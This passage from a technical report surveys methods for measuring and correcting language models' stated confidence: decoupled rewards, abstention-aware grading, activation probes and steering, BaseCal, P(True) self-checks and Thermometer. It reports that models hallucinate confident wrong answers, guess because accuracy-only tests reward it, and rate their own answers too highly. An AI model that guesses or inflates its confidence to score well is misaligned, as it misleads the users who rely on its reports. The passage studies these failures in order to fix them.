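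Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization has the model write a solution and then state its confidence, and rewards the two parts separately. The solution tokens receive the usual reward for correctness. The confidence tokens receive more reward the closer the stated confidence is to the average of the answer's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of the eight responses that were right. Across the five benchmarks, accuracy was 60.8%, about the same as with ordinary training, and ECE was 0.128. Methods that combined both aims in one reward also improved calibration, but reduced accuracy somewhat.

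The proof that the remedy yields calibrated confidence assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, but the reward used in training is an absolute distance, which is not strictly proper. If 70% of the responses to a problem are right and the model cannot distinguish them from the wrong ones, a confidence of 0.85 earns the highest expected reward, so training still favors some overconfidence.

### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

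Developers also test their models mostly on correctness alone. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such tests help keep models guessing. In their account, even calibrated base models make errors, because text contains many arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that no pattern can predict. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory implies that a base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may assign each guess a suitably low probability, but the guess reads like any other sentence. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

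Post-training could teach a model to write "I don't know" in such cases. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the paper, stresses that hallucinations are avoidable for this reason. But most tests discourage admitting uncertainty. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, an answer with a chance $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$, so guessing beats "I don't know" whenever $p$ is above zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives at most partial credit for "I don't know".

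They propose that each test question should state a confidence threshold $t$ and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, with zero for "I don't know". The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at 0.9. A model has what the researchers call behavioural calibration if it answers only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold, whatever the threshold is. Testers can check this without asking the model for a number. The version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, keeps the central claim that accuracy-based tests reward unwarranted guessing.

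Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense accept the argument and extend it to calibration in general. They expect standard training to keep degrading calibration as long as developers don't measure it. Training experiments also support the argument's claim about incentives. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

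*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a reply on open models, distinguishes in its title between abstaining and following a stated threshold. A model that declines the same fifth of the questions at every penalty abstains without applying the threshold. This matters for the proposed tests because only a test at several thresholds would reveal the difference.

Kalai and colleagues explain the shortage of "I don't know" answers better than they explain inflated confidence. Accuracy-based tests would not penalise a model that guessed on every question and attached an accurate probability to each guess. Kalai and colleagues also analysed grading rules, not training runs, so it remains unknown how much overconfidence comes from tests. Tests are unlikely to be the only cause, since DPO, which learns from preferences between responses, also damaged calibration in Mistral 7B. The chat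 format may also be part of the problem, since earlier studies had tested post-trained models only in that format, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues point out.

### An accuracy signal inside the model

Post-training might destroy a model's information about its own accuracy, or only stop that information from affecting the confidence the model reports. A correction that reads the target model's internal states can use only the information that remains there.

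Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for information about accuracy in activations, the numbers that a model computes internally at each layer. They studied three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and their instruction-tuned versions. They measured accuracy on each question as the share of 50 sampled answers that were right. They then fitted a linear probe, which predicts this share from a weighted sum of the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy.

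Miao and Ungar fitted a second probe to predict stated confidence, using prompts that asked the model for its confidence but not for an answer. The weights of the two probes were nearly at right angles. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 at every layer. They conclude that the model contains information about its accuracy but does not use it when stating its confidence.

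Their steering experiments show that stated confidence can be adjusted along a direction in the model's activations. They calculated the average difference in activations between high and low stated confidence, then added multiples of it while the model was writing. For base Mistral 7B on mathematics problems, average stated confidence was 65% without steering, 23% with the strongest negative steering and 99% with the strongest positive steering. Directions taken from base models also worked in the instruction-tuned versions, lowering average stated confidence in Llama 3.1 8B from 88% to as low as 11%. A two-step correction, which reads the accuracy signal and then steers stated confidence to match, improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

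The near-orthogonality is weaker evidence than the steering. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and two random directions in such a space are almost always nearly orthogonal. The result also depends on the method and the prompt. When Miao and Ungar defined both directions by average differences in activations, the cosine similarity reached +0.26 on prompts that asked only for a confidence rating. It fell as low as −0.63 when the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in one response.

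These measurements come from a base model, so they cannot show that post-training caused the separation. They suggest that stated confidence is already poorly connected to accuracy before post-training. The probe was trained on the model's graded answers, so its success shows that a trained probe can extract the signal, but not that the model could report it if asked differently.

Ma and colleagues trained a small network to predict correctness from the token probabilities of the trained Qwen3-8B model, and its average AUROC was only 0.575. They conclude that reinforcement learning had distorted the model's internal representation. But the same model's plain token-probability confidence had an AUROC of 0.749, so the network failed to use information that was in its input. The network also had no access to the activations, where Miao and Ungar found their signal.

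### Recovering calibration from the base model

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the base model to correct the confidence of its post-trained version, without graded answers. The simpler of its methods, BaseCal-ReEval, runs the post-trained model's answer through the base model and averages the probabilities the base model assigns to the answer's tokens. This requires running a second full model for every answer.

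BaseCal-Proj avoids most of that extra computation. It fits a linear map that approximates the base model's final-layer activations from the post-trained model's, using activations recorded from both models on the same questions and answers. In use, the post-trained model still writes the answer, and the base model's output layer converts the mapped activations into token probabilities.

The table gives the ECE for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Temperature scaling appears for comparison because, unlike the other methods, it uses labelled answers.

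| Question set | Model's own token probabilities | BaseCal-Proj | BaseCal-ReEval | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.039 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.249 | 0.246 | 0.046 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.209 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.313 | 0.296 | 0.091 |
| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.034 | 0.038 | 0.031 |

BaseCal-Proj provides better evidence than BaseCal-ReEval of what survives post-training. BaseCal-ReEval takes its probabilities from an intact base model, so it could work even if post-training had erased everything. BaseCal-Proj starts from the post-trained model's own activations and recovers most of the same improvement with a single linear map, so those activations must still contain much of the base model's information.

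On TriviaQA and MMLU, both methods calibrate nearly as well as temperature scaling without needing its labels, but on Natural Questions and SQuAD they remove less than half of the calibration error. Pre-training does not calibrate the average probability of an answer's tokens, so a base model's average is not guaranteed to match its accuracy on every set of questions.

Tan and colleagues also tested versions of Olmo 2, a fully open model, from successive stages of post-training, and found that each training method impaired calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues had found much less harm from training on example conversations, but they used a different model and measured agreement among its samples. It is therefore unclear how much that stage alone harms calibration.

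BaseCal needs the base version of the target model, which the developers of most commercial models do not release. An earlier method, from *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025), can use another developer's base model. It fits a temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closer to the base model's. With Google's Gemma 3 12B as the base model, it reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%. Tan and colleagues note that this method works only on multiple-choice questions.

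## Checking free-text answers by asking yes, no or maybe

Temperature scaling needs a fixed list of options with a probability for each. Free-text questions, unlike multiple-choice ones, don't have such a list. A common workaround is to let the model answer freely and then ask it whether the answer is correct, allowing only a few replies such as "yes", "no" and "maybe".

### Why a sentence's probability is not its chance of being true

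Suppose that, when asked for the first US president, a model writes "George Washington" 40% of the time, "Washington" 30%, "It was George Washington" 20% and a wrong name 10%. No single sentence has a probability above 0.4, although the model names the right man 90% of the time. The probability of a meaning is the sum over all its phrasings:

$$p(\text{meaning} \mid x) = \sum_{y \text{ with that meaning}} p(y \mid x)$$

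Researchers can only estimate an answer's total probability across all its phrasings, for example from repeated samples, because nobody can list every phrasing. Even the exact total may differ from the chance that the answer is true. If a model must name a prime number below 10 and picks 2, 3, 5 and 7 equally often, each answer has a probability of 0.25 even though all four are correct.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, saw phrasing affect calibration even on multiple-choice questions. Their larger models were well calibrated when they picked an option's letter, which is a single token with no alternative phrasings, and less so when they had to write out the option's text.

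### Turning an answer into a question with fixed replies

The conversion gives free text the same format:

1. The target model writes an answer.
2. A program puts the question and the answer into a new prompt, asks whether the answer is correct, and lists the permitted replies.
3. The program reads the probability that the model gives to each reply as its next token.
4. A person or another program grades the original answer against ground truth.
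5. Over many questions, the developer compares the probabilities with the grades.

With two replies, the confidence is the share that goes to "yes":

$$c = \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})}$$

Dividing the probability of "yes" by the total for "yes" and "no" excludes the probability the model gives to other tokens. If "yes" has 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the confidence is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The check turns a free-text answer into a multiple-choice question with a one-token answer, so the usual measures and corrections apply. Shen and colleagues use this conversion to extend Thermometer to free text. If a provider hides token probabilities, a user can repeat the check and count the replies. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tests this method among other variants.

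Some researchers record only which reply the model chose. *LUMOS* (2026) sorts the results into four outcomes, by whether the answer was right and whether the model called it correct, and reports the share of the model's judgments that were right. That share does not measure calibration, because a model that is right 90% of the time would score 90% by approving everything it wrote.

### P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the self-check as P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when the alternative is "False". They used four language models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, none post-trained.

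They first had the models judge options from existing multiple-choice questions, showing either the correct option or a random wrong one. The largest model was well calibrated, except for some overconfidence near 0 and 1. They then had the models judge their own answers to trivia questions, arithmetic, school mathematics problems, programming tasks and passages with a missing last word. This was harder, and without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. A model's own mistakes are often harder to reject than random wrong options because they are more plausible to the model that wrote them. Consistent with this, models of every size were better at classifying answers written by smaller models.

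Two changes to the prompt improved the check. The first was showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them. In the paper's example, the samples for the third US president are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington, and the model must classify "James Monroe" as right or wrong. With the list, the model can use the fact that Thomas Jefferson came up more often. This helped considerably on short answers but less on programs and written-out mathematics. The second change was adding 20 solved examples of the check, which improved calibration more than AUROC. Using both changes gave the best Brier scores. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than answers in general, and the difference grew with model size.

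The good calibration depended on those examples, which were graded answers that Kadavath and colleagues drew from the same test as the questions. A user with a new task and no graded answers would have to use a fixed prompt, which was less well calibrated.

Later researchers have mostly applied P(True) to post-trained chat models, which Kadavath and colleagues expected to be worse calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the difference in calibration on MMLU by asking about each of the four options in turn. The table gives the ECE of P(True).

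| Model | Base version | Post-trained version in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.191 | 0.233 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.027 | 0.113 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 | 0.214 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.133 | 0.194 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.021 | 0.655 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.043 | 0.318 |

Post-training made P(True) less well calibrated in all six models, though by very different amounts. P(True) was still better calibrated than a stated percentage in every one of them.

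The check's value also varies with the task. On questions about tables, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.61 for three models. For one, a Gemini model, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.812, compared with 0.507 for P(True). In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), the check reduced a measure of overconfident wrong answers from 88.5 to 39.7, but ECE fell only from 0.357 to 0.340. ECE also counts underconfidence, so the check probably lowered confidence in right answers too.

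Meyer and colleagues had models write P(True) as a number in a second message. DeepSeek Flash was well calibrated when it stated its confidence along with its answers, but underconfident in the second message, where its P(True) averaged 0.776 against an accuracy of 0.909. For Claude Sonnet 5, the second message gave a slightly higher AUROC (0.959 instead of 0.937), but the difference means little because there were only eight errors.

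### What "maybe" means

Most published checks allow two replies, but BSDetector, described by Chen and Mueller (2023) in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, allows three. Chen and Mueller had found that models asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 nearly always gave more than 90, so they offered "Correct", "Incorrect" and "I am not sure" instead, and scored these 1, 0 and 0.5. BSDetector asks two such follow-up questions and averages the scores. It then adds 0.3 times this average to 0.7 times a measure of how well the answer agrees with five further samples.

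On trivia, commonsense and school mathematics questions, the combined score separated right answers from wrong ones better than the follow-up questions or the likelihood of the answer did alone. But Chen and Mueller chose the 0.5 score for "not sure" without measuring it. They evaluated the method by AUROC, which cannot show whether answers marked "not sure" are right half the time. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same three scores when describing the method.

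In an invented example, a model answers 200 questions and checks each answer by replying yes, no or maybe. A person then grades all the answers to measure what each reply means.

| Reply | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Score under the 1, 0.5, 0 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 120 | 84 | 70% | 1 |
| Maybe | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0.5 |
| No | 30 | 12 | 40% | 0 |

"Yes" is overconfident if a reader takes it to mean certainty, because 36 of the 120 approved answers are wrong. "No" rejects many right answers. A product that deleted every answer marked "no" would lose 12 right answers to remove 18 wrong ones. "Maybe" is right more often than half the time, so a score of 0.5 is slightly underconfident. Under the fixed scores, the ECE is

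$$0.60 \times 0.30 + 0.25 \times 0.10 + 0.15 \times 0.40 = 0.265$$

Replacing the scores with the measured accuracies of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40 brings the ECE on these answers to zero and lowers the Brier score from 0.303 to 0.222. A constant confidence of 0.63, the model's overall accuracy, would give a Brier score of 0.233, so the replies contain only a little information. The AUROC stays at 0.61.

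These accuracies are also uncertain. With 50 answers, the 95% interval for "maybe" runs from about 46% to 74%, which includes the 70% measured for "yes". The developer would need several hundred more graded answers to be confident that the two accuracies differ. The developer should also check how often the model replies "maybe". Kadavath and colleagues found that even their largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely when they added it to multiple-choice questions, and a model could underuse "maybe" in the same way.

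In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2025) argue that a phrase such as "maybe" should be represented as a probability distribution over confidences rather than a single number, because one person may use it for a range of probabilities and different people use different ranges. For "maybe" they suggest a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 2, which is centred on 0.5 and puts about 57% of its weight between 0.3 and 0.7. When they calculate ECE, an answer with this phrase counts partly towards every bin the distribution covers.

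Their main human example comes from 2,662 pairs of radiology reports from a Boston hospital. They treated the chest X-ray report as the prediction and the more detailed CT report as the truth. Radiologists tended to be underconfident with words such as "possibly" and overconfident with words such as "likely", but the pattern varied by condition and individual. The proposed correction calculates how often a writer should replace one phrase with another. For suspected fluid in the lungs, it recommends "may" in place of some uses of "present" and "likely".

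Wang, Lam and colleagues also had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro express confidence with 12 fixed phrases, and calculated ECE by converting each phrase to the mean of its distribution. The ECE was 0.06 to 0.17 on science exam questions but 0.22 to 0.28 on TruthfulQA, so the phrases matched accuracy much less well on TruthfulQA. Fitting a correction to half of TruthfulQA reduced the ECE on the other half to between 0.04 and 0.11, depending on the model and method. These tests used the same kind of questions for fitting and testing, so they do not show that a phrase's meaning measured on science questions would hold on TruthfulQA.

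Models were better calibrated with phrases and distributions that GPT-4o had proposed than with distributions from a survey of people, so the best-calibrated meaning of a phrase may not be the one readers assume. A person who reads "likely" will not know what probability the word stands for, so it is safer to show the measured percentage instead.

### Errors in the grades

A self-check is tested against graded answers, so grading errors make the test less reliable. Grading multiple-choice answers only requires comparing letters, but grading free text requires deciding whether two texts mean the same thing. Shen and colleagues used ROUGE-L for this, which scores two texts by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order. If the reference answer is "George Washington", the wrong answer "George Bush" scores 0.5, because half its words match and it contains half of the reference.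 The right answer "It was Washington" scores only 0.4.

ROUGE-L also favours short answers, according to *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025). Many confidence measures also depend on length, so a method can appear to detect errors when its scores and the grader's both vary with length. In the paper's tests, counting the words or characters in an answer competed well with real confidence measures under text-overlap grading, but came last when a language model did the grading.

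Model graders agree with human judgments more often than text-overlap measures do. A typical prompt, from *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), contains the question, the reference answer and the answer to be graded, with an instruction to accept an answer that is more specific or less specific than the reference if it still answers the question. But a model grader can give a different verdict on a second run. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) also shows that a researcher could improve a favoured method's ranking through the choice of grader.

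Meyer and colleagues found a worse failure when they had Claude Sonnet 5 check 100 biographical claims against Wikipedia articles. The model marked 20 claims as contradicted, and a manual review overturned 15 of those verdicts. Reference answers can also be wrong. The reference answer to one trivia question was that the tennis player Jimmy Connors won ten Grand Slam titles, so the correct answer, eight, counted as an error.

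*Addressing Pitfalls* notes that purely random grading errors affect all methods' AUROC equally if there is enough data. They still distort calibration. If a grader reverses a share $e$ of its verdicts at random, answers with a true accuracy of $a$ appear to have an accuracy of

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = a + e(1-2a)$$

With $a = 0.95$ and $e = 0.05$, the apparent accuracy is 0.905. A perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident by 4.5 points, and a correction trained on those grades would lower the model's confidence. Developers can estimate this error by having people regrade a sample, including answers that the grader accepted.

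### Wording and the choice of tokens

Changing the prompt often changes the answer too, which makes it hard to tell why the confidence changed. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) avoids this by keeping the question, the answer and the grade fixed while varying the context in which it reads the token probabilities. Meyer and colleagues also kept answers fixed when they reworded their P(True) question, and the rewording did not consistently raise or lower AUROC. A paraphrase raised it from 0.920 to 0.944 for DeepSeek Flash and lowered it from 0.959 to 0.927 for Sonnet.

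Stated confidence was fairly stable in other tests. In *I-CALM* (2026), GPT-4o mini had similar Brier scores and ECEs across four paraphrases of a prompt. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two wordings on 100 questions for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet and found correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between the resulting confidences. These results are compatible with the shifts Meyer and colleagues saw. An average over many questions can stay the same while individual answers cross a threshold, and a correlation does not change if one wording adds ten points to every confidence.

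A self-check based on token probabilities also requires choosing which token to use, because a model may have several for the same word. Llama 2 has one "Yes" token that begins a new word and another that can appear inside one. In *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering*, Giovannotti and Gammerman (2024) compared the two on ordinary yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, using both the probability of "Yes" among all tokens and its share of the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". With the tokens that begin a word, the probability among all tokens was well calibrated only near a temperature of 1.8. No temperature calibrated it with the tokens that can appear inside a word.

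Giovannotti and Gammerman corrected this by fitting a non-decreasing step function from score to accuracy on about 2,500 labelled questions. The fitted function gave low errors for both pairs of tokens at all but the lowest temperatures. The labelled questions came from the same collection as the test questions, so the method still needs labels from the task, though it removes the dependence on tokens.

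### Questions with several right answers

Agreement among samples fails on questions with more than one right answer. Wang, Ni and colleagues give the example of naming an over-the-counter drug for a headache. If a model answers "acetaminophen" in 6 of 20 samples and "ibuprofen" in 12, then 18 answers are right, but agreement gives acetaminophen a confidence of only 0.3. A self-check should work better, because the model judges whether the answer is correct rather than whether it would repeat it.

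To test this, they built MACE, a set of 12,000 factual questions, each with one, two, four or six right answers. The table gives average results for the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B.

| Right answers per question | Accuracy | Agreement among samples | P(True) | P(True) with candidate answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 51.3% | 79.2% | 88.1% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 48.9% | 79.0% | 87.8% |
| 4 | 59.9% | 40.2% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
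| 6 | 61.7% | 35.9% | 75.4% | 87.8% |

As the number of right answers per question rose from one to six, accuracy rose by 14 points while agreement fell by 15. P(True) fell by only 4 points and was far too high throughout. Its overconfidence shrank from 31 to 14 points, mostly because the questions became easier to answer.

P(True) was also worse than agreement at ranking answers. On questions with a single right answer, its AUROC was 72.9%, compared with 80.2% for agreement. When Wang, Ni and colleagues mixed all four kinds of question, the figures fell to 66.7% and 75.3%. Showing the model other candidate answers, much as Kadavath and colleagues had done, raised the AUROC of P(True) to 76.0% on single-answer questions and 71.1% on the mixture. But it also worsened calibration, because it raised the confidence of an already overconfident model by 9 to 12 points. Anyone who shows the model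 other candidates therefore needs to recalibrate afterwards.

Wang, Ni and colleagues propose adding up the token probabilities of all the sampled answers, so that having several different right answers no longer lowers the confidence. This method had the highest AUROC on the mixture, 76.7%. However, it gives one confidence for the whole question, so it doesn't show which of two sampled answers is wrong.

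### Judging its own answers

In a chat, the answer that the model checks is usually in its own earlier turn. In a June 2026 experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, this placement raised the percentages that models stated. On MMLU, it affected P(True) the least of the three kinds of confidence they tried, and verbal ratings from "very low" to "very high" the most, at 26.8 points. The table shows how much higher P(True) and its ECE were when the answer was in the model's turn instead of the user's, averaged over six open-weight models.

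| Questions | Increase in P(True) | Increase in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU with four options | 15.8 points | 0.098 |
| MMLU without options | 7.5 points | 0.063 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 19.5 points | 0.142 |
| TruthfulQA | 9.4 points | 0.071 |

The last three rows are the most relevant to free text because in those tests the model sees no list of options. The increase varied widely between models around these averages. On MMLU without options, it was 20 points for Gemma 3 4B and less than 1 point for Qwen3 30B. For GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model in the study, the increase on ordinary MMLU was 7.6 points.

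Kadavath and colleagues had already suspected that models might be overconfident about their own samples, but their comparison could not separate the effect of authorship from that of difficulty, because the mistakes a model makes are also the ones it rates most plausible. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared identical answers, which rules out difficulty as the explanation. Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with their users, would have had the opposite effect, making answers in the user's turn look better.

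The remedy is to copy the model's answer into a new user message and ask there whether it is correct. This needs no training and works through an ordinary chat interface. The model then judges the answer as if someone else had written it, which would lose information only if models have special knowledge of their own answers. A developer should also start a fresh conversation for the check. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that, in the dialogues it studied, P(True) barely changed when someone repeated the question or agreed with the answer, but did change when someone contradicted the answer with a wrong alternative.

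Moving the answer from the model's turn to the user's reduces overconfidence but doesn't eliminate it. Only one of the four options in an MMLU question is right, so a model's confidences in them should add up to 100%. When the options were in the model's turn, the average totals were between about 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. The totals fell to between about 135% and 243% when the options were in the user's turn.

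## Thermometer: predicting the correction for a new task without labels

Fitting a temperature requires graded answers from the task, as does measuring how often a model's "yes" is right. Users often have none. *Method prevents an AI model from being overconfident about wrong answers*, a news article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, gives the example of a company that wants a model to answer customers' questions about a new product but is unlikely to have a set of such questions with correct answers. Thermometer, which Shen and colleagues at MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab presented at ICML 2024, predicts the temperature for such a task from its questions alone. It is the starting point for the auxiliary calibration models in the rest of this report, and IBM later used it to train an adapter for its own models.

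### How it predicts a temperature

When the target model processes a prompt $x$, its last layer produces a list of numbers, $\phi(x)$, from which the model computes a score for every possible next token. In LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, an open-weight chat model that Meta released in 2023, the list has 4,096 numbers. Thermometer is a small neural network, $\psi$, that takes this list as input and outputs one positive number. The temperature for a task is the average of these outputs over the task's $N$ prompts:

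$$\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\psi(\phi(x_n))$$

A program then divides the target model's scores by $\tau$, as in ordinary temperature scaling. The model's answers stay the same, and the extra computation makes it only about 0.5% slower.

Training uses labelled questions from many tasks and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a training task at random and draw 128 of its questions.
2. Run the small network on each question's features and average the 128 outputs to get a temperature.
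3. Divide the target model's scores by this temperature and calculate the NLL of the correct answers.
4. Change the small network's weights to lower this loss, leaving the target model as it is.

The researchers keep the version of the network with the lowest loss on held-out questions from the training tasks. Training takes little compute because the target model never changes, so they can calculate its features once and store them.

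Training uses the correct answers only in the third step, to compute the loss. The network's only input is the prompt's features, so once trained it can produce a temperature for a task without any answers. For example, if the target model is very overconfident on legal questions, training raises the temperature for prompts with similar features. This works on a new task only if features and overconfidence are related in the same way there. Two tasks with similar features get similar temperatures, even if the model is right far more often on one than on the other.

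The full training objective adds a prior, a term that favours some temperatures before the network has seen any data. For $K$ training tasks, the network's weights should maximise

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{N_k}\log p(y_n^k \mid x_n^k, \tau_k) + \lambda \log p(\tau_k)\right]$$

where $y_n^k$ is the correct answer to question $n$ of task $k$. (The paper's main equation has a minus sign before the prior, which would penalise the temperatures it is meant to favour, but the step-by-step algorithm has the right sign.) The prior $p(\tau)$ is a gamma distribution that peaks at 1, the temperature that leaves the model unchanged. It is a weak preference, because the distribution is so spread out that its mean is 5. Shen and colleagues also gave it little weight, with $\lambda = 0.01$. A weight of 1 held the temperatures too low and left more calibration error, while a weight of zero made training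 unstable.

The averaging comes from treating each task's temperature as an unknown quantity with a probability distribution. Each prompt contributes a bell curve centred on the network's output for that prompt, with a variance fixed at 0.01. The product of $N$ such curves is another bell curve, centred on the average output and with a variance of $0.01/N$. For the 1,533 questions on professional law in MMLU, the combined curve has a standard deviation below 0.003, so the researchers use the average as the temperature. The temperature is not necessarily accurate to within 0.003, because the curve's width depends on the variance of 0.01 that they chose.

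### How many prompts a new task needs

An average over a few prompts may differ from the average over all the prompts that users will eventually send. Shen and colleagues bound this difference with Bernstein's inequality, a standard result about averages of random quantities. Suppose the network's output never exceeds $C$ and has variance $V$ across the task's prompts. For $N$ prompts drawn at random, the difference is at most

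$$\frac{4}{3}\,C\,\frac{\ln N}{N} + 2\sqrt{\frac{V \ln N}{N}}$$

with probability at least $1 - 2/N^2$. The paper gives the second term as $\sqrt{2V\ln N/N}$, which is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ because of a wrong constant in the proof, but the bound shrinks at the same rate either way. If the output never exceeds 5 and has a variance of 0.25, the bound is 0.52 for 100 prompts, 0.13 for 1,000 and 0.04 for 10,000. The resulting change in ECE is at most this difference multiplied by the steepest rate at which ECE changes with temperature.

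In practice, far fewer prompts were enough. On MMLU, the average ECE was 0.081 when the researchers used one prompt to set the temperature, 0.074 with 16 and 0.078 with 128, and these differences are within the margin of error. The bound covers only the error from having too few prompts. If a task is unlike any in training, the average could be the wrong temperature even with a million prompts.

### Results on exam questions, varied tasks and free text

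Shen and colleagues tested Thermometer on each of MMLU's 57 subjects after training it on the other 56. They did the same with 23 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench, which are much more varied and include arithmetic, spotting logical fallacies and recognising digits drawn with text characters. For free-text answers they used MRQA, a reading-comprehension benchmark, training on six of its datasets and testing on six others. They also repeated the multiple-choice tests with FLAN-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model with a different architecture.

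The most useful comparison is between Thermometer and a single shared temperature, fitted to the labelled questions of all the training tasks and applied unchanged to the new task. Neither method needs labels from the new task, so any advantage Thermometer has comes from adapting the temperature to the task. The last column shows temperature scaling fitted with all of the new task's labels, which is the target for Thermometer. All figures are average ECEs.

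| Target model and test tasks | Uncorrected | Shared temperature | Thermometer | Task's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, MMLU | 0.260 | 0.119 | 0.078 | 0.062 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, BIG-bench | 0.233 | 0.087 | 0.090 | 0.044 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, MRQA free text | 0.127 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 0.029 |
| FLAN-T5-XL, MMLU | 0.181 | 0.093 | 0.080 | 0.063 |
| FLAN-T5-XL, BIG-bench | 0.192 | 0.121 | 0.078 | 0.043 |

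On MMLU, Thermometer reduced LLaMA's ECE in all 57 subjects, but most of the improvement did not depend on adapting the temperature to the subject. A single shared temperature lowered the average ECE by 0.141, and Thermometer lowered it by a further 0.041. Adapting mattered even less when measured by NLL, a proper score. The shared temperature reduced NLL from 1.760 to 1.253, Thermometer reduced it to 1.220, and temperatures fitted to each subject's own labels reduced it to 1.205. LLaMA was overconfident on almost every subject, so any sensible temperature above 1 helped a great deal.

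The remaining ECE of 0.078 may be mostly noise. MMLU's subjects have about 250 test questions on average, and Shen and colleagues sorted the answers into ten bins. With 250 questions, a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences were spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.9 would still have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance. Temperatures fitted to each subject's own labels gave roughly the same ECE, so a better method could have improved little on this benchmark.

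On BIG-bench, the results differed between models. For LLaMA, Thermometer only matched the shared temperature, and both left about twice as much error as a temperature fitted to each task's own labels. For FLAN-T5-XL, Thermometer beat the shared temperature on 20 of the 23 tasks. The variety of the tasks therefore cannot fully explain the tie for LLaMA, and a developer could not have known beforehand which model would benefit.

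Methods that prompt the model differently did worse than Thermometer on MMLU. Asking LLaMA to state its confidence gave an ECE of 0.315, which is worse than no correction. Averaging its probabilities over different orders of the answer options gave 0.196 but requires running the model several times for each question.

### What the free-text result measures

For MRQA, the target model read a passage and answered a question "in as few words as possible". It then checked its own answer by choosing "A. Yes" or "B. No". Thermometer predicted a temperature for the choice between these two letters.

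Thermometer's ECE was 0.006 lower than the shared temperature's, a difference smaller than the margin of error on either figure, and it was lower on four of the six datasets. Averaging LLaMA's probabilities over different option orders worked about as well, with an ECE of 0.067. Unlike on MMLU, fitting a temperature to each dataset's own labels worked much better than all of these methods, with an ECE of 0.029. This test shows that a correction trained on some reading-comprehension datasets carries over to others, but it gives little evidence that predicting a separate temperature for each dataset helps.

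The grading was also lenient. Shen and colleagues counted an answer as right if its ROUGE-L score against the reference was above zero, so sharing a single word was enough. They chose this rule because the model often added words to a correct answer, but it also accepts wrong answers that happen to overlap with the reference. Under this rule, the share of answers the model judged correctly ranged from 70.5% on a dataset of textbook questions to 88.7% on one about relations between entities. A temperature trained on these grades calibrates the model to a looser standard than most users would apply, so answers given 80% confidence would be right less than 80% of the time under a stricter standard.

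### Transfer to other benchmarks and larger models

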